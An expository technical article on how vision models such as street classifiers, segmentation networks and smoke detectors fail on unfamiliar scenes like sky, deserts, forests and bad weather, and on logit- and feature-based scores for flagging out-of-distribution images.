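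For the street classifier, this kind of error depends on whether backgrounds differ between its classes. Cars and trucks stand on the same asphalt, so the road hardly helps the classifier tell them apart. Road signs often appear against the sky. If sky appears behind signs more often than behind vehicles, the classifier can lower its training loss by treating sky as evidence of a sign, and it could then label a photograph of a cloud "road sign".

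### Texture and colour

In December 2017 London's Metropolitan Police was using software to search suspects' phones and computers for indecent images. Mark Stokes, the force's head of digital forensics, said the software sometimes flagged pictures of deserts, which many people use as screensavers. *British police AI keeps tagging desert photos as 'nudes'* (Bayle, 2017) relays his explanation from The Telegraph that the software was "thinking it is skin color". Stokes did not describe a test of this guess or say how often the error occurred. The force had searched 53,000 devices in the previous year. PetaPixel's *UK Police Have a Porn-Spotting AI That Gets Confused by Desert Photos* adds that the software was quite good at recognising drugs, guns and money.

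Sand can resemble skin in its smooth, curved surface as well as its colour. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested how much convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard type of image model at the time, rely on surface texture. They used software to give an object in one photograph the surface of another, so that a cat, for instance, kept its outline but had an elephant's skin. In the experiments, four networks and 97 people sorted images into 16 everyday categories.

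When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the three other networks. The rest of these answers matched the texture. Many of the mixed pictures were hard to recognise, and the percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue.

Texture can also lead a model to see an object when there is no outline. ResNet-50 labelled a close-up of elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 81.4% confidence. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as an image region whose statistical properties are the same throughout, which describes many photographs of sand, leaves or cloud. Unlike the elephant skin, which came from one of the network's classes, sand belongs to none of the three street classes.

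The same experiments give some reason to doubt that colour alone explains the errors on desert pictures. All four networks recognised objects about as well in greyscale as in colour, but their accuracy dropped sharply when only a black silhouette or an edge drawing remained. However, these networks were ordinary object classifiers, and software that searches for naked skin may well depend more on colour. Only a test of the police software with recoloured desert pictures could show whether it does.

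Geirhos and colleagues traced the preference for texture to the training data. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer revealed the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape 81% of the time when shape and texture conflicted, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for one trained on those photographs. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on the ordinary photographs brought accuracy to 76.7%. The network can thus learn to classify without relying on texture, but training on ordinary photographs does little to discourage that reliance.

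Very small patches of texture can also help a model classify an image. One network in the study used only evidence from 9-by-9-pixel patches, with no information about how they fitted together. The correct class was still among its five highest-scoring answers for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

### Patches of sky and picture borders

A classifier may need only scattered pixels to reach high confidence. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for the smallest part of a picture that would keep the network's confidence in its answer above a chosen threshold. They use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network assigns a class with high confidence based on a part that contains nothing meaningful to a person.

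For the small CIFAR-10 pictures, the search repeatedly tests what happens when it hides each remaining pixel, and removes the one that lowers confidence least. In this way it ranks the pixels by importance and finds a small set S for which

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

where f_c is the confidence in the predicted class c, x_S is the picture with everything outside S hidden, and τ is the chosen threshold. Hidden pixels take the average value over all images. ImageNet pictures have far too many pixels for this, so the researchers used the network's gradients, which estimate the effect of hiding each pixel, and removed many pixels at once.

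On CIFAR-10, models needed on average less than 5% of a picture's 1,024 pixels, or about 50 pixels, to reach 99% confidence. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.14% of the picture for 90% confidence. These pixels often lay outside the object. They followed the plate and table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and consisted of sky for a traffic light and a street sign.

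Four people who tried to classify the 5% fragments from CIFAR-10 were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. New networks trained and tested only on such fragments did almost as well as networks trained on whole pictures, with one type reaching 92.49% accuracy on fragments and 92.52% on whole pictures. Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns of the dataset, so ordinary accuracy tests would not expose the problem.

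That conclusion may be too strong. A trained network's prediction determined which pixels to keep, so their arrangement could itself reveal the class to the new networks. When the researchers kept a random 5% instead, accuracy was only 50.25%. This is still five times the rate for guessing, so even a few pixels chosen without regard to the class carry considerable information.

The fragments' locations can also depend on the search method. ImageNet fragments clustered at the picture borders, but on CIFAR-10 the pattern changed with the method, and one cluster along the bottom edge came from how the method broke ties. Fragments found with one network rarely worked for another. One network classified its own fragments with 94.8% accuracy, while three others reached 26% to 29% on the same fragments. A patch of sky that leads one street model to see an object may therefore not have that effect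 on another.

These experiments do not show that a model would label a photograph of the sky "traffic light", because the rest of the photograph is not blank and could favor other classes. They suggest a way to check a street model before use. MIT's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* proposes finding the smallest fragment that a car's network classifies as a stop sign. If that fragment is a tree branch, the car might stop where there is no sign.

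### The moon and the sun as traffic lights

On 23 July 2021 a Tesla driver posted a video of his car's display repeatedly showing the low moon as a yellow traffic light. The moon was unusually yellow that night. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* includes his complaint that the car kept starting to slow down. He described the slowing as slight but noticeable, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*.

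*Tesla Autopilot/FSD Quirk*, a forum post by another owner, describes a similar mistake with the sun. During a highway drive, haze had turned the low sun orange, and the car's display showed one yellow traffic light after another. The car drove normally, but it did not have the Full Self-Driving package. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon*, by Business Insider's Levin, mentions owners whose cars had made similar mistakes with billboards and Burger King signs.

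A low moon, a hazy sun and a distant yellow traffic light all look like small, bright, yellowish discs above the road. Mistaking the moon or sun for a traffic light fits Lang's familiarity trap, the confusion of close lookalikes. Relying more on shape would not prevent this error, because the shapes match. The drivers' reports cannot confirm the cause, however, and they don't show how often the moon is in view without causing the error. One way to tell the two apart is that a traffic light looks larger as the car approaches, while the moon stays the same size.

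### Cloud and fog as smoke

*Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires* (2022) describes a working camera system that can mistake clouds, fog and chimney smoke for wildfire smoke. A human operator therefore has to confirm each alert before it reaches the fire services.

*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) reports that such errors persist in two small detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s. Their false alarms came mostly from things that look like smoke or fire, including a forest in fog, clouds over mountains and a warm wall lamp in a bedroom. Some alarms from hillside cameras were for a small spot near the horizon and may have been correct, because the spot could have been distant smoke that the labellers missed.

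With the alarm threshold set to detect 95% of all pictures with fire or smoke, the two detectors found 91.8% and 91.4% of those that showed smoke alone. A lower threshold would catch more faint smoke but also raise more false alarms on cloud and fog. Unlike a street classifier shown a cloud, these detectors have the right kind of label for the scenes they monitor, but thin smoke and fog can look almost the same in a single picture.

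### Detectors under green and purple skies

Strange scenery does not always cause errors. In *Out-of-distribution sky color and image segmentation*, Fort (2021) tested Mask R-CNN, a model that finds and outlines individual objects, on a photograph of a car park at Stanford. He recoloured the blue sky green, purple and yellow, and the model outlined the cars just as well each time. On a film poster of an astronaut on Mars, it recognised the person with 99% confidence whether the background was green or blue.

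The model detected a few objects that were not there. It labelled part of the astronaut and his bag a "horse", with 47% confidence on the green background and 22% on the blue one. Fort suspects that the astronaut's brownish colour caused this, since the "horse" appeared on both backgrounds. On the yellow background, the model labelled his helmet lamp a bottle. In a picture of a Martian valley from a television series, it found all four people but also made several low-confidence detections in the background.

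Fort used only a few pictures, and almost all contained people or cars. His results show that models can still recognise familiar objects under an unfamiliar sky, but Shane's hills contained no objects. Recolouring also leaves texture and outlines intact, so it does not test the cues that Geirhos and colleagues found most important.

The type of model probably matters too. A detector judges separate regions of a picture and can discard them all, so it need not label anything on an empty hillside. The camera-trap experiments are consistent with this. On mean average precision, which penalises both missed objects and false detections, detectors that drew boxes around animals scored about 77% at familiar locations and 71% at new ones. When Beery and colleagues used the most confident picture from each burst, the scores were about 85% at both. The classifiers in the same study made more than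 twice as many errors at new locations as at familiar ones.

### Whether newer models still make these errors

Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks generally coped better with a changed background, even though they also extracted more information from backgrounds. Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models, including CNNs, vision transformers and CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and found the problem in all of them. For some of the newer designs, the missing object's class was among the top five answers for up to about 40% of the emptied scenes, while the rates for CLIP and the CNNs were lower.

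Bersch and colleagues also measured what happens as an object and its background become less related. In an ImageNet network, each class has a vector of weights in the last layer, and similar classes tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between classes i and j is

D_ij = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖)

where u_i and u_j are the two weight vectors. The researchers rescaled this distance and averaged it over ten networks. They then pasted objects onto the emptied scenes, from closely related pairs to very distant ones. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the two ends of the scale, and CLIP followed the same trend.

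Natural scenes caused most of the interference, while scenes with buildings or other human surroundings more often helped recognition as the distance grew. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more like one another and so create stronger expectations about what belongs in them. The decline in recognition remained when the researchers allowed for the pasted objects' size, position and visible edges, which can make them look artificial. But it depended on how they defined distance, and the curves looked different when they used distances between words or positions in a dictionary-like hierarchy.

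One vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches, misclassified some pictures even though many patches pointed to the correct object. The correct class was among its top five answers in 98.7% of these cases, so the network had detected the object but given too much weight to competing evidence. Most of the decline in accuracy came from other pictures, in which few patches pointed to the object.

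Wildfire cameras offer a direct test of object hallucination, in which a model reports things that a picture does not contain. *AI4Fire* (2026) gave 112 camera frames with smoke and 112 without to six vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. The six included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Judging single frames, the models reported smoke in at most 2.4% of the smoke-free ones, or two or three frames. But they detected smoke in only 50.9% to 64.3% of the frames that contained it, so the low false-alarm rate may partly reflect a general tendency not to report smoke.

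Showing the models a reference frame for comparison raised the share of smoke they found to between 55.4% and 74.1%. False alarms also rose for four of the six models, to between 2.4% and 6.0%. All the frames came from 28 camera sequences around 17 fires, so these rates may not hold for a foggy valley with no fire. The models were also told what to look for, whereas Shane's labelling service could attach any label in its vocabulary to an empty hillside.

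## How do models built for streets and factories perform in natural terrain and weather?

A semantic segmentation model has to assign a class to every pixel, whereas a detector can leave an empty hillside unlabeled. Street segmentation models usually assign one of the 19 classes used to score results on Cityscapes: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain, sky, person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. All except vegetation, terrain and sky are people, vehicles or things people have built.

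As with whole photographs, training does not discourage confident labels for things outside the list. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), a collection of street photographs taken in bad weather and at night, uses the same 19 classes and leaves the pixels of all other objects out of both training and scoring. A pond beside the road therefore adds nothing to the loss, no matter which label the model gives it or how confidently.

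### One frame through the label list

A robot's image of a forest clearing might be 25% sky, 30% trees, 15% tall grass, 20% muddy track, 6% pond and 4% boulder. The table compares the Cityscapes classes with the 64 classes of GOOSE, a German off-road dataset. *The GOOSE Dataset for Perception in Unstructured Environments* (Mortimer, Hagmanns and colleagues, 2023) presents the dataset's 10,000 labelled images, which were recorded over a year from a converted Volkswagen.

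| Part of the frame | GOOSE class | Closest of the 19 Cityscapes classes |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | sky | sky |
| Trees | tree crown, tree trunk | vegetation |
| Tall grass | high grass | vegetation or terrain |
| Muddy track | soil | terrain, perhaps road |
| Pond | water | none |
| Boulder | rock | none |

In Cityscapes, "vegetation" means upright plants such as trees and hedges, while "terrain" means grass, soil and sand. Tall grass falls between the two. A model could acceptably label mud as terrain, but it would give a dry lawn the same label. Cityscapes has no correct label for a pond or a boulder. A model could mistake a smooth grey pond for wet asphalt, or one that reflects clouds for sky.

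"Terrain" is also one of the less reliable labels on ordinary streets. The usual measure for a single class is intersection over union:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels correctly given the class, FP the number wrongly given it, and FN the number that belong to the class but were given another label. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes. *FisherTune* (2025) lists results by class for a Cityscapes-trained model built on DINOv2, a large pretrained image network. On the ACDC photographs, the model's IoU was 83.4% for vegetation but 55.3% for terrain. On BDD100K, another street dataset, the figures were 86.1% and 42.8%. In open country, a street model would therefore have to rely heavily on the terrain label, which it already often gets wrong beside roads.

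### A street model in a forest

To isolate the effect of moving from streets to natural terrain, researchers need to train a model only on street images and then test it on labelled off-road images. In *Navigation-Oriented Scene Understanding for Robotic Autonomy*, Humblot-Renaux, Marchegiani and colleagues (2021) trained a network called SegNet on Cityscapes with its 30 original classes and tested it on 366 images from Freiburg Forest, which a robot had recorded on forest trails.

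The two datasets have different labels, so the researchers translated both into three levels of driveability. Paved roads and paths are "preferable", ground such as grass or sand is "possible", and obstacles and sky are "impossible". They numbered the levels 3, 2 and 1 and reported the root-mean-square error instead of mIoU:

RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ (p_i − t_i)²]

Here p_i is the predicted level of pixel i, t_i is the true level, and N is the number of pixels. The table gives the error for SegNet and for two retrained versions. Kitti contains city streets, and WildDash contains difficult driving scenes from more than 100 countries.

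| Training data and labels | Cityscapes | Kitti | Freiburg Forest | WildDash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, object classes | 0.210 | 0.353 | 0.660 | 0.491 |
| Cityscapes, driveability levels | 0.207 | 0.317 | 0.491 | 0.402 |
| Eight street and off-road datasets, driveability levels | 0.226 | 0.304 | 0.258 | 0.380 |

Squaring these values gives the mean squared error, which is easier to interpret. The street model's 0.210 on Cityscapes becomes 0.044, which would result if 4.4% of pixels were one level off, or if 1.1% were two levels off. Its 0.660 in the forest becomes 0.436, which would result if 44% of pixels were one level off, or if 11% were two levels off. The mean squared error was almost ten times as high in the forest as on Cityscapes, but less than three times as high on Kitti's unfamiliar streets.

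The second row shows that some of the error came from the training labels, because learning driveability from the same street photographs reduced the forest error to 0.491. The change of labels may not explain the whole reduction, since this version also learned to treat near misses as less serious and to concentrate on the ground close to the robot. The version in the third row had the lowest forest error, but its training data included off-road images from three other datasets.

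Colour seems to have caused some of the street model's errors in the forest. In another comparison, Cityscapes-trained SegNet recognised 99.5% of the "impossible" pixels on Cityscapes but only 89.1% of those in the forest, so it marked about one in nine as ground a robot could use. A version trained and tested in greyscale did slightly worse on Cityscapes, at 98.9%, but better in the forest, at 92.5%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that the colour model associated dark grey with road, which does not help on brown forest paths.

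Direct tests of this kind seem scarce. *Improving Zero-shot 3D Semantic Mapping in Offroad with Geometric Priors* (2026) describes research on zero-shot segmentation in off-road conditions as very limited. Zero-shot segmentation is segmentation without training on labelled examples of the task.

A model trained in one natural place can work well in another. *OFFSEG* (2021) reports an mIoU of 74.38% for a network trained on RUGD, a collection of off-road images, and tested on a university campus that was not in its training data. The network identified traversable ground as a single class, and a separate colour-based step divided it into mud, mulch and gravel. The score is therefore not comparable with results from models that distinguish many classes, and it does not measure how a model trained only on street images would perform.

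### How the choice of classes changes the score

A model's score in any test across datasets depends on how researchers match the two sets of classes. Suppose the street model labels the sky in the forest frame "sky", the trees and tall grass "vegetation", and the track, pond and boulder "terrain". If researchers match "terrain" to soil, 90% of the pixels count as correct. Sky and vegetation each have an IoU of 100%. Soil has an IoU of 20 / (20 + 6 + 4), or 67%, because the pond and boulder count as false positives. Water and rock each have an IoU of 0%, so the mIoU over the five classes is 53%. If researchers exclude every pixel without a Cityscapes class, the same output scores 100%.

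Classes with the same name may also cover different things. Cityscapes has a class "road" and GOOSE has a category "road", but GOOSE puts asphalt under "terrain" and uses "road" for sidewalks, curbs, road markings and the like. Matching the two datasets' labels by name would count a correctly recognised asphalt road as an error.

A similar problem probably contributed to SegNet's error in the forest. A dirt trail is the preferred route there, but a Cityscapes model can reasonably label it "terrain". If "terrain" translates to "possible", as the examples of grass and sand suggest, the prediction is off by one level even though the label is correct. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that their translation ignores context, noting that a dirt path may be the best route in a forest but not in a city.

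The number of levels also affected the result. Models trained on the same photographs from all eight datasets had a forest error of 0.284 with three levels, 0.310 when they could only separate roads and paths from everything else, and 0.445 when they could only separate free space from obstacles. A model that only separates free space from obstacles treats grass and trail as equally suitable for driving, so it cannot show the robot where the trail is.

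### Street designs retrained off-road

Much off-road research uses networks designed for streets but retrains them on off-road images. These tests measure how hard off-road scenes are for a suitably trained model, not how much accuracy a model trained only on street images loses there.

Jiang, Osteen and colleagues (2020) recorded images on three unpaved trails at a Texas A&M research site for *RELLIS-3D Dataset*. They trained two networks on 3,302 of the images and tested them on 1,672. HRNet+OCR had an mIoU of 51.55%, compared with 81.1% when trained and tested on Cityscapes. Gated-SCNN had 52.92% off-road and 74.7% on Cityscapes.

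Much of the difference from Cityscapes comes from rare classes. Sky, grass, trees and bushes make up 94% of the labelled pixels, and HRNet+OCR reached an IoU of 96.9% for sky and 90.2% for grass. It scored 9.5% for poles, 4.6% for buildings, 0.7% for water and zero for logs, the four classes with the fewest labels. Leaving out these four raises its mean to about 65%, so rarity doesn't explain the whole difference. Jiang and colleagues also blame unclear boundaries, such as those between bushes and grass, which made labelling and prediction harder.

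Results on GOOSE are similar. The DDRNet network had an mIoU of 70.23% when trained on broad categories such as vegetation and terrain, and 46.53% when trained on the fine classes. None of the three image networks in the study achieved an IoU above 10% for water, even though it was a separate category in both cases. A separate label is therefore not enough if the training images show too few examples.

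Even human labellers may disagree about natural boundaries. In *Terrain-Enhanced Resolution-aware Refinement Attention for Off-Road Segmentation*, Choi and An (2025) give the example of wet soil turning into shallow water, and argue that pixel-accurate labels are impractical there. Some of the model error measured off-road therefore reflects disagreement about where one material ends and the next begins.

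Merging classes raises scores but can hide serious mistakes. *A Cross-Scale Decoder with Token Refinement for Off-Road Semantic Segmentation* (Choi and An, 2026) sorts the RELLIS-3D labels into six groups: smooth, rough, bumpy, forbidden, obstacle and background. A retrained network, OCRNet, scored 66.81% mIoU on these groups, about 15 percentage points more than HRNet+OCR scored on the full list of labels, although the networks and training also differed. OCRNet's IoU was 60.44% for the "forbidden" group, which contains water and bushes. Bushes are far more common than water in these images, so a network could reach that score while missing nearly all the water.

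Pixel accuracy can be even more misleading. On RUGD, with the same six groups, a network called DANet had an average accuracy of 88.81% but an mIoU of only 44.14%. Its IoU for smooth ground (concrete and asphalt) was 2.26%. The network largely failed to identify the surfaces that are easiest to drive on, but this had little effect on its accuracy.

### Which mistakes matter to a vehicle

The six groups come from *GA-Nav* (Guan, Kothandaraman and colleagues, 2021), which argues that a robot often does not need to distinguish a tree from a pole, because it has to avoid both. The system turns the predicted groups into penalties for a route planner. Smooth ground has no penalty, and the penalty rises for rough, bumpy and forbidden ground and for obstacles. Mistaking a pole for a tree therefore does not change the route, but mistaking a pond for smooth ground could send the robot into the water.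 Ordinary mIoU counts a mislabelled pixel the same way in both cases.

The danger also depends on the vehicle. Mortimer and colleagues note that high grass and bushes may be passable for one robot and not for another. RELLIS-3D has separate classes for puddles and deeper water because depth matters too. HRNet+OCR had an IoU of 73.9% for puddles but only 0.7% for deeper water, which the robot cannot cross.

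A newer dataset, ORAD-3D, has ground labels that reflect these risks. Min, Mei and colleagues (2025) explain in *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving* that an earlier dataset only separated road from everything else, whereas theirs distinguishes safe road, uncertain edges, puddles, rocks, vehicles and pedestrians. Its 57,808 frames come from 145 drives in China, and more than half show rain, fog or snow. Although the dataset is described as "off-road", 22% of its frames show cement or asphalt surfaces and only 2% show mud, so a model could have a high average score and still perform poorly on mud.

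### The same streets in bad weather

Bad weather is a simpler case than natural terrain because the street classes still apply. For the ACDC dataset, Sakaridis and colleagues drove through Switzerland and chose 4,006 images for labelling, divided almost equally among fog, night, rain and snow. They also drove each route in clear daylight, so labellers could use a clear photograph of the same place to identify a road edge under snow or a building in the dark.

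The first three rows of the table show the mIoU that models trained on Cityscapes achieved on ACDC. Sakaridis and colleagues tested HRNet and RefineNet, which are older networks. *Mamba as a Bridge* (2025) reports the result for DINOv2, which was adapted to street images with a method called Rein. The last row shows the result for HRNet when it was trained on ACDC itself.

| Model and training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
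|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet, Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| RefineNet, Cityscapes | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| DINOv2 with Rein, Cityscapes | 79.48 | 55.92 | 72.45 | 70.57 |
| HRNet, ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |

When trained on Cityscapes, HRNet's mIoU fell from 80.4% on that dataset to 35.3% on ACDC as a whole. When trained on ACDC, it scored 75.0% there, so most of the 45-point loss was due to training on the wrong kind of image rather than to weather making details unrecognisable. HRNet was the best of four networks trained on ACDC, but it did worse on ACDC than RefineNet when both were trained on Cityscapes. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that HRNet had overfitted, or adapted too closely, to Cityscapes. Training it on both datasets gave 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, so adding ACDC did not reduce its accuracy in clear weather.

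The datasets differ in camera, country and roads as well as weather, and another experiment in the study suggests that these other differences mattered. The network DeepLabv3+ scored 42.0% on snow when trained on Cityscapes and 70.5% when trained on ACDC's snow images. Training only on ACDC's fog images gave 59.1% on snow, which closes 60% of the gap. The fog images also raised its score at night from 25.0% to 40.7%, even though they were taken in daylight. Part of the gain may come from the fog images sharing a camera model and country with the other ACDC images, and part could come from learning from low-contrast images. The experiment can't separate the two.

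Each condition also causes its own mistakes. In snow, DeepLabv3+ had its lowest scores for road and sidewalk, probably because they look alike when covered. Buildings, vegetation, signs and sky were harder to segment at night. Fog most affected classes of small objects, such as people and bicycles, and Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that distant objects become too faint and small to segment.

The DINOv2 model lost much less accuracy than the older networks, and in fog it even outperformed HRNet trained on ACDC. Night remained its weakest condition. The gain fits the earlier finding by Roschewitz and colleagues that pretraining improves calibration under covariate shift, although calibration is not the same as accuracy.

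A good result on one fog dataset does not guarantee a good result on another. *FisherTune* also tested a DINOv2 model with all of its weights fine-tuned on Cityscapes. The model reached an mIoU of 75.2% on ACDC's rain images and 76.8% on its snow images, but only 50.4% on Foggy Zurich and 55.3% on Foggy Driving, which are small datasets with 40 and 101 labelled images. Artificial fog is probably a poor substitute for real fog. *MC-PanDA++* (2026) notes that earlier work on adapting panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects, to bad weather had used only Cityscapes images with added fog. In its test on ACDC's real weather, a basic adaptation method scored 5.5 points lower than no adaptation.

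Softmax confidence did little to identify the unreadable parts of an image. Sakaridis and colleagues marked pixels that annotators had labelled or relabelled after looking at clear images or video. Their score rewards low confidence on these pixels and high confidence elsewhere. DeepLabv3+, trained on ACDC, scored 67.8 with its softmax confidence and 70.0 with its confidence set to 100% everywhere. With perfect knowledge of the marked pixels, it would have scored 73.3. Even a network trained on images of bad weather was therefore too unsure about pixels that people could recognise, too sure about those they could not, or both.

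### Does terrain cost more accuracy than weather?

The SegNet model trained on Cityscapes object classes offers the closest comparison, because Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used the same measure for all its tests. Its mean squared error was 0.24 on WildDash and 0.44 in Freiburg Forest. WildDash includes unfamiliar countries and unusual obstacles as well as bad weather and darkness, so the error there is not due to weather alone. The treatment of dirt trails may have inflated the forest error. The result suggests that the forest was harder than difficult roads, but does not give a reliable figure for how much harder.

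Even after retraining on suitable images, models also lost more accuracy off-road than in bad weather. HRNet's mIoU in bad weather was only 5.4 points below its Cityscapes result, while HRNet+OCR, trained on RELLIS-3D, scored 29.5 points below its own Cityscapes result. But RELLIS-3D includes several very rare classes, and mIoU gives each of them the same weight as sky or grass.

Weather on a street is mainly a covariate shift, meaning that the same classes look different. A better network can learn to handle this, as DINOv2 seems to do when it recognises a road through fog. Regardless of these measurements, open country adds a semantic shift, because it contains things that are missing from the label list. A model restricted to the 19 Cityscapes classes cannot label a pond "water", however good its features are.

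### Inspection models outside their usual conditions

Because factory images hardly vary in lighting or distance, training gives an inspection model little reason to ignore changes in brightness or position.

Suppose a simple inspection system compares the brightness of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, with the average of many intact bottles, and reports a defect when the difference exceeds 10. One part of the glass normally has a value of 120, and a scratch lowers it to 90. If the lamp loses a tenth of its brightness, the value for intact glass falls to 108, and the system reports a defect because the difference is 12. Raising the limit to 15 would prevent this false alarm, but the system would then miss a faint scratch with a value of 107 under the original lamp. Systems that compare learned features instead of brightness may tolerate such changes better, but testing this requires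 images taken under different lighting.

On a hillside, a classifier with the labels "cracked" and "intact" could err towards either label. Fissures in rock, bare twigs and their shadows are thin dark lines, so a model that relies on such lines could detect cracks throughout a natural scene. The drift towards a constant output that Kang and colleagues observed could instead make it predict "intact", which is usually the more common label in its training data. These are predictions based on how such models learn. Testing them would require photographs taken with different lamps, from new camera positions and outdoors.

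## How can a model's outputs be used to flag an unfamiliar image?

Most detectors turn an image x into a single number, the OOD score S(x), and compare it with a threshold γ. The system accepts the image if S(x) ≥ γ and rejects it otherwise. Developers need only familiar images to set γ. For example, they might score 1,000 street photographs kept out of training and set γ so that the 950 with the highest scores pass. Huang and Li (2021) give 95% in *MOS* as an example of the share of familiar images that should pass, and many other researchers use the same figure.

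The threshold therefore controls how many street photographs the system wrongly rejects, while the number of dunes it wrongly accepts depends on how well the score separates dunes from street photographs. Many scores need no change to the classifier, so developers can add them to a network already in use.

### Scores computed from the logits

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence:

S(x) = max_k p_k

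A classifier should be less confident about an image that fits none of its classes, and Li and colleagues note that this score is still competitive with more elaborate ones. Its weakness is that softmax uses only the gaps between the logits. The maximum logit omits the softmax step:

S(x) = max_k z_k

It keeps the overall level of the evidence, which is useful if new kinds of object activate fewer familiar features, as Dietterich and Guyer found. But it ignores all the other logits. The energy score includes them:

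S(x) = T ln[exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

The table compares the scores for three invented images, with the temperature T set to 1. The logits are for car, truck and road sign.

| Image | Logits | Confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 4, 1, 0.5 | 0.93 | 4 | 4.08 |
| Car | 12, 9, 8.5 | 0.93 | 12 | 12.08 |
| Van | 4, 4, 0.5 | 0.49 | 4 | 4.71 |

Confidence cannot distinguish the cloud from the car. A threshold of 8 on either of the other scores would reject the cloud and accept the car. Real networks seldom show such a clear contrast, because weight decay makes it hard for all the logits to rise together, so the scores will lead to the same decision more often than this example suggests.

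The van shows how they can disagree. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, compare the formulas algebraically. Rearranging their result for T = 1 gives

energy score = maximum logit − ln(confidence)

If two images have the same maximum logit, the one with lower confidence gets the higher energy score. This makes sense for a van that looks like both a car and a truck, because vans are common on streets, but it is a disadvantage for a landscape whose textures happen to raise two logits at once. The energy score can exceed the maximum logit by at most ln K, where K is the number of classes. This limit is 1.10 for three classes and 6.91 for ImageNet's 1,000.

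The best score differed across the ImageNet networks that Shijo and colleagues compared. Confidence did best on one, the energy score on another and the maximum logit on a third. Their own method sorts the logits by size, finds the ranks that best separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and adds or subtracts the logits at those ranks, depending on the network. To choose the ranks without real OOD images, they blend pairs of training photographs and sample unlikely feature vectors. A street classifier with three classes offers few ranks to choose from, because it has only two logits besides the largest.

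Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead average the gaps between the largest logit and the others. With the logits sorted so that z₁ is the largest, the score is

S(x) = [(z₁ − z₂) + (z₁ − z₃) + … + (z₁ − z_K)] / (K − 1)

This score keeps the size of the gaps, which softmax compresses, but still ignores the overall level, so the cloud and the car both score 3.25. Liang and colleagues prove that their score accepts no more OOD images than softmax confidence does if the softmax temperature exceeds 2(K − 1). For 1,000 classes, the temperature must exceed 1,998, so the proof does not cover an ordinary classifier with a temperature of 1.

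### Distances between features

The features contain information that the logits lack. If a street classifier has 512 features and three classes, its last layer reduces 512 numbers to three, so the features can change in at least 509 independent directions without affecting any logit. A score based on distances between feature vectors can detect such changes.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features h(x) lie from the nearest class average, relative to the usual variation in the training data:

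S(x) = −min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Because of the minus sign, familiar images score higher. Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 25 and 1. An image that differs from the class average by 4 in only the first feature has a squared distance of 16/25, or 0.64, while the same difference in only the second gives a squared distance of 16.

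With a single Σ, the method assumes that the features of every class form a cluster of the same oval shape. The nearest-neighbour score makes no such assumption:

S(x) = −‖h(x) − h₍ₖ₎‖

where h₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest feature vector from the training set. This requires storing and searching the training features. Researchers often first divide each feature vector by its length, which discards a potentially useful signal, since Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tend to produce shorter vectors.

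Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, try to recover some of this information. They record the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer of the network and calculate a Mahalanobis distance from them. They then convert this distance and the nearest-neighbour distance into logarithmic scores and add the scores. They combine the distances because Mahalanobis distance works well on far-OOD images but poorly on near-OOD ones.

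Rajasekaran and colleagues also add a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which makes the Mahalanobis distance more like straight-line distance. A constant of 1 worked well on all their datasets. Li and colleagues found something similar with the features of an ImageNet network. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance with a matrix that treats all directions alike, the statistical model fitted familiar images less well, but detection steadily improved. Evidently, unfamiliar images don't always stand out in the directions in which familiar images vary least.

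### Combining logits and features

Hybrid scores use both sources of information. A well-known example is ViM, short for virtual-logit matching. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe it as combining an energy term with the length of the feature residual, the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. They define a residual of this kind as

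r(x) = (I − VVᵀ)(h(x) − μ)

where μ is the average feature vector, the columns of V are the main directions, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose a network has three features, and those of all the street photographs lie in a flat plane. If a landscape produces features 2 units above that plane, its residual has a length of 2. A last layer that reads only positions within the plane would give the landscape the same logits as a street photograph directly below it. The residual would still reveal the difference.

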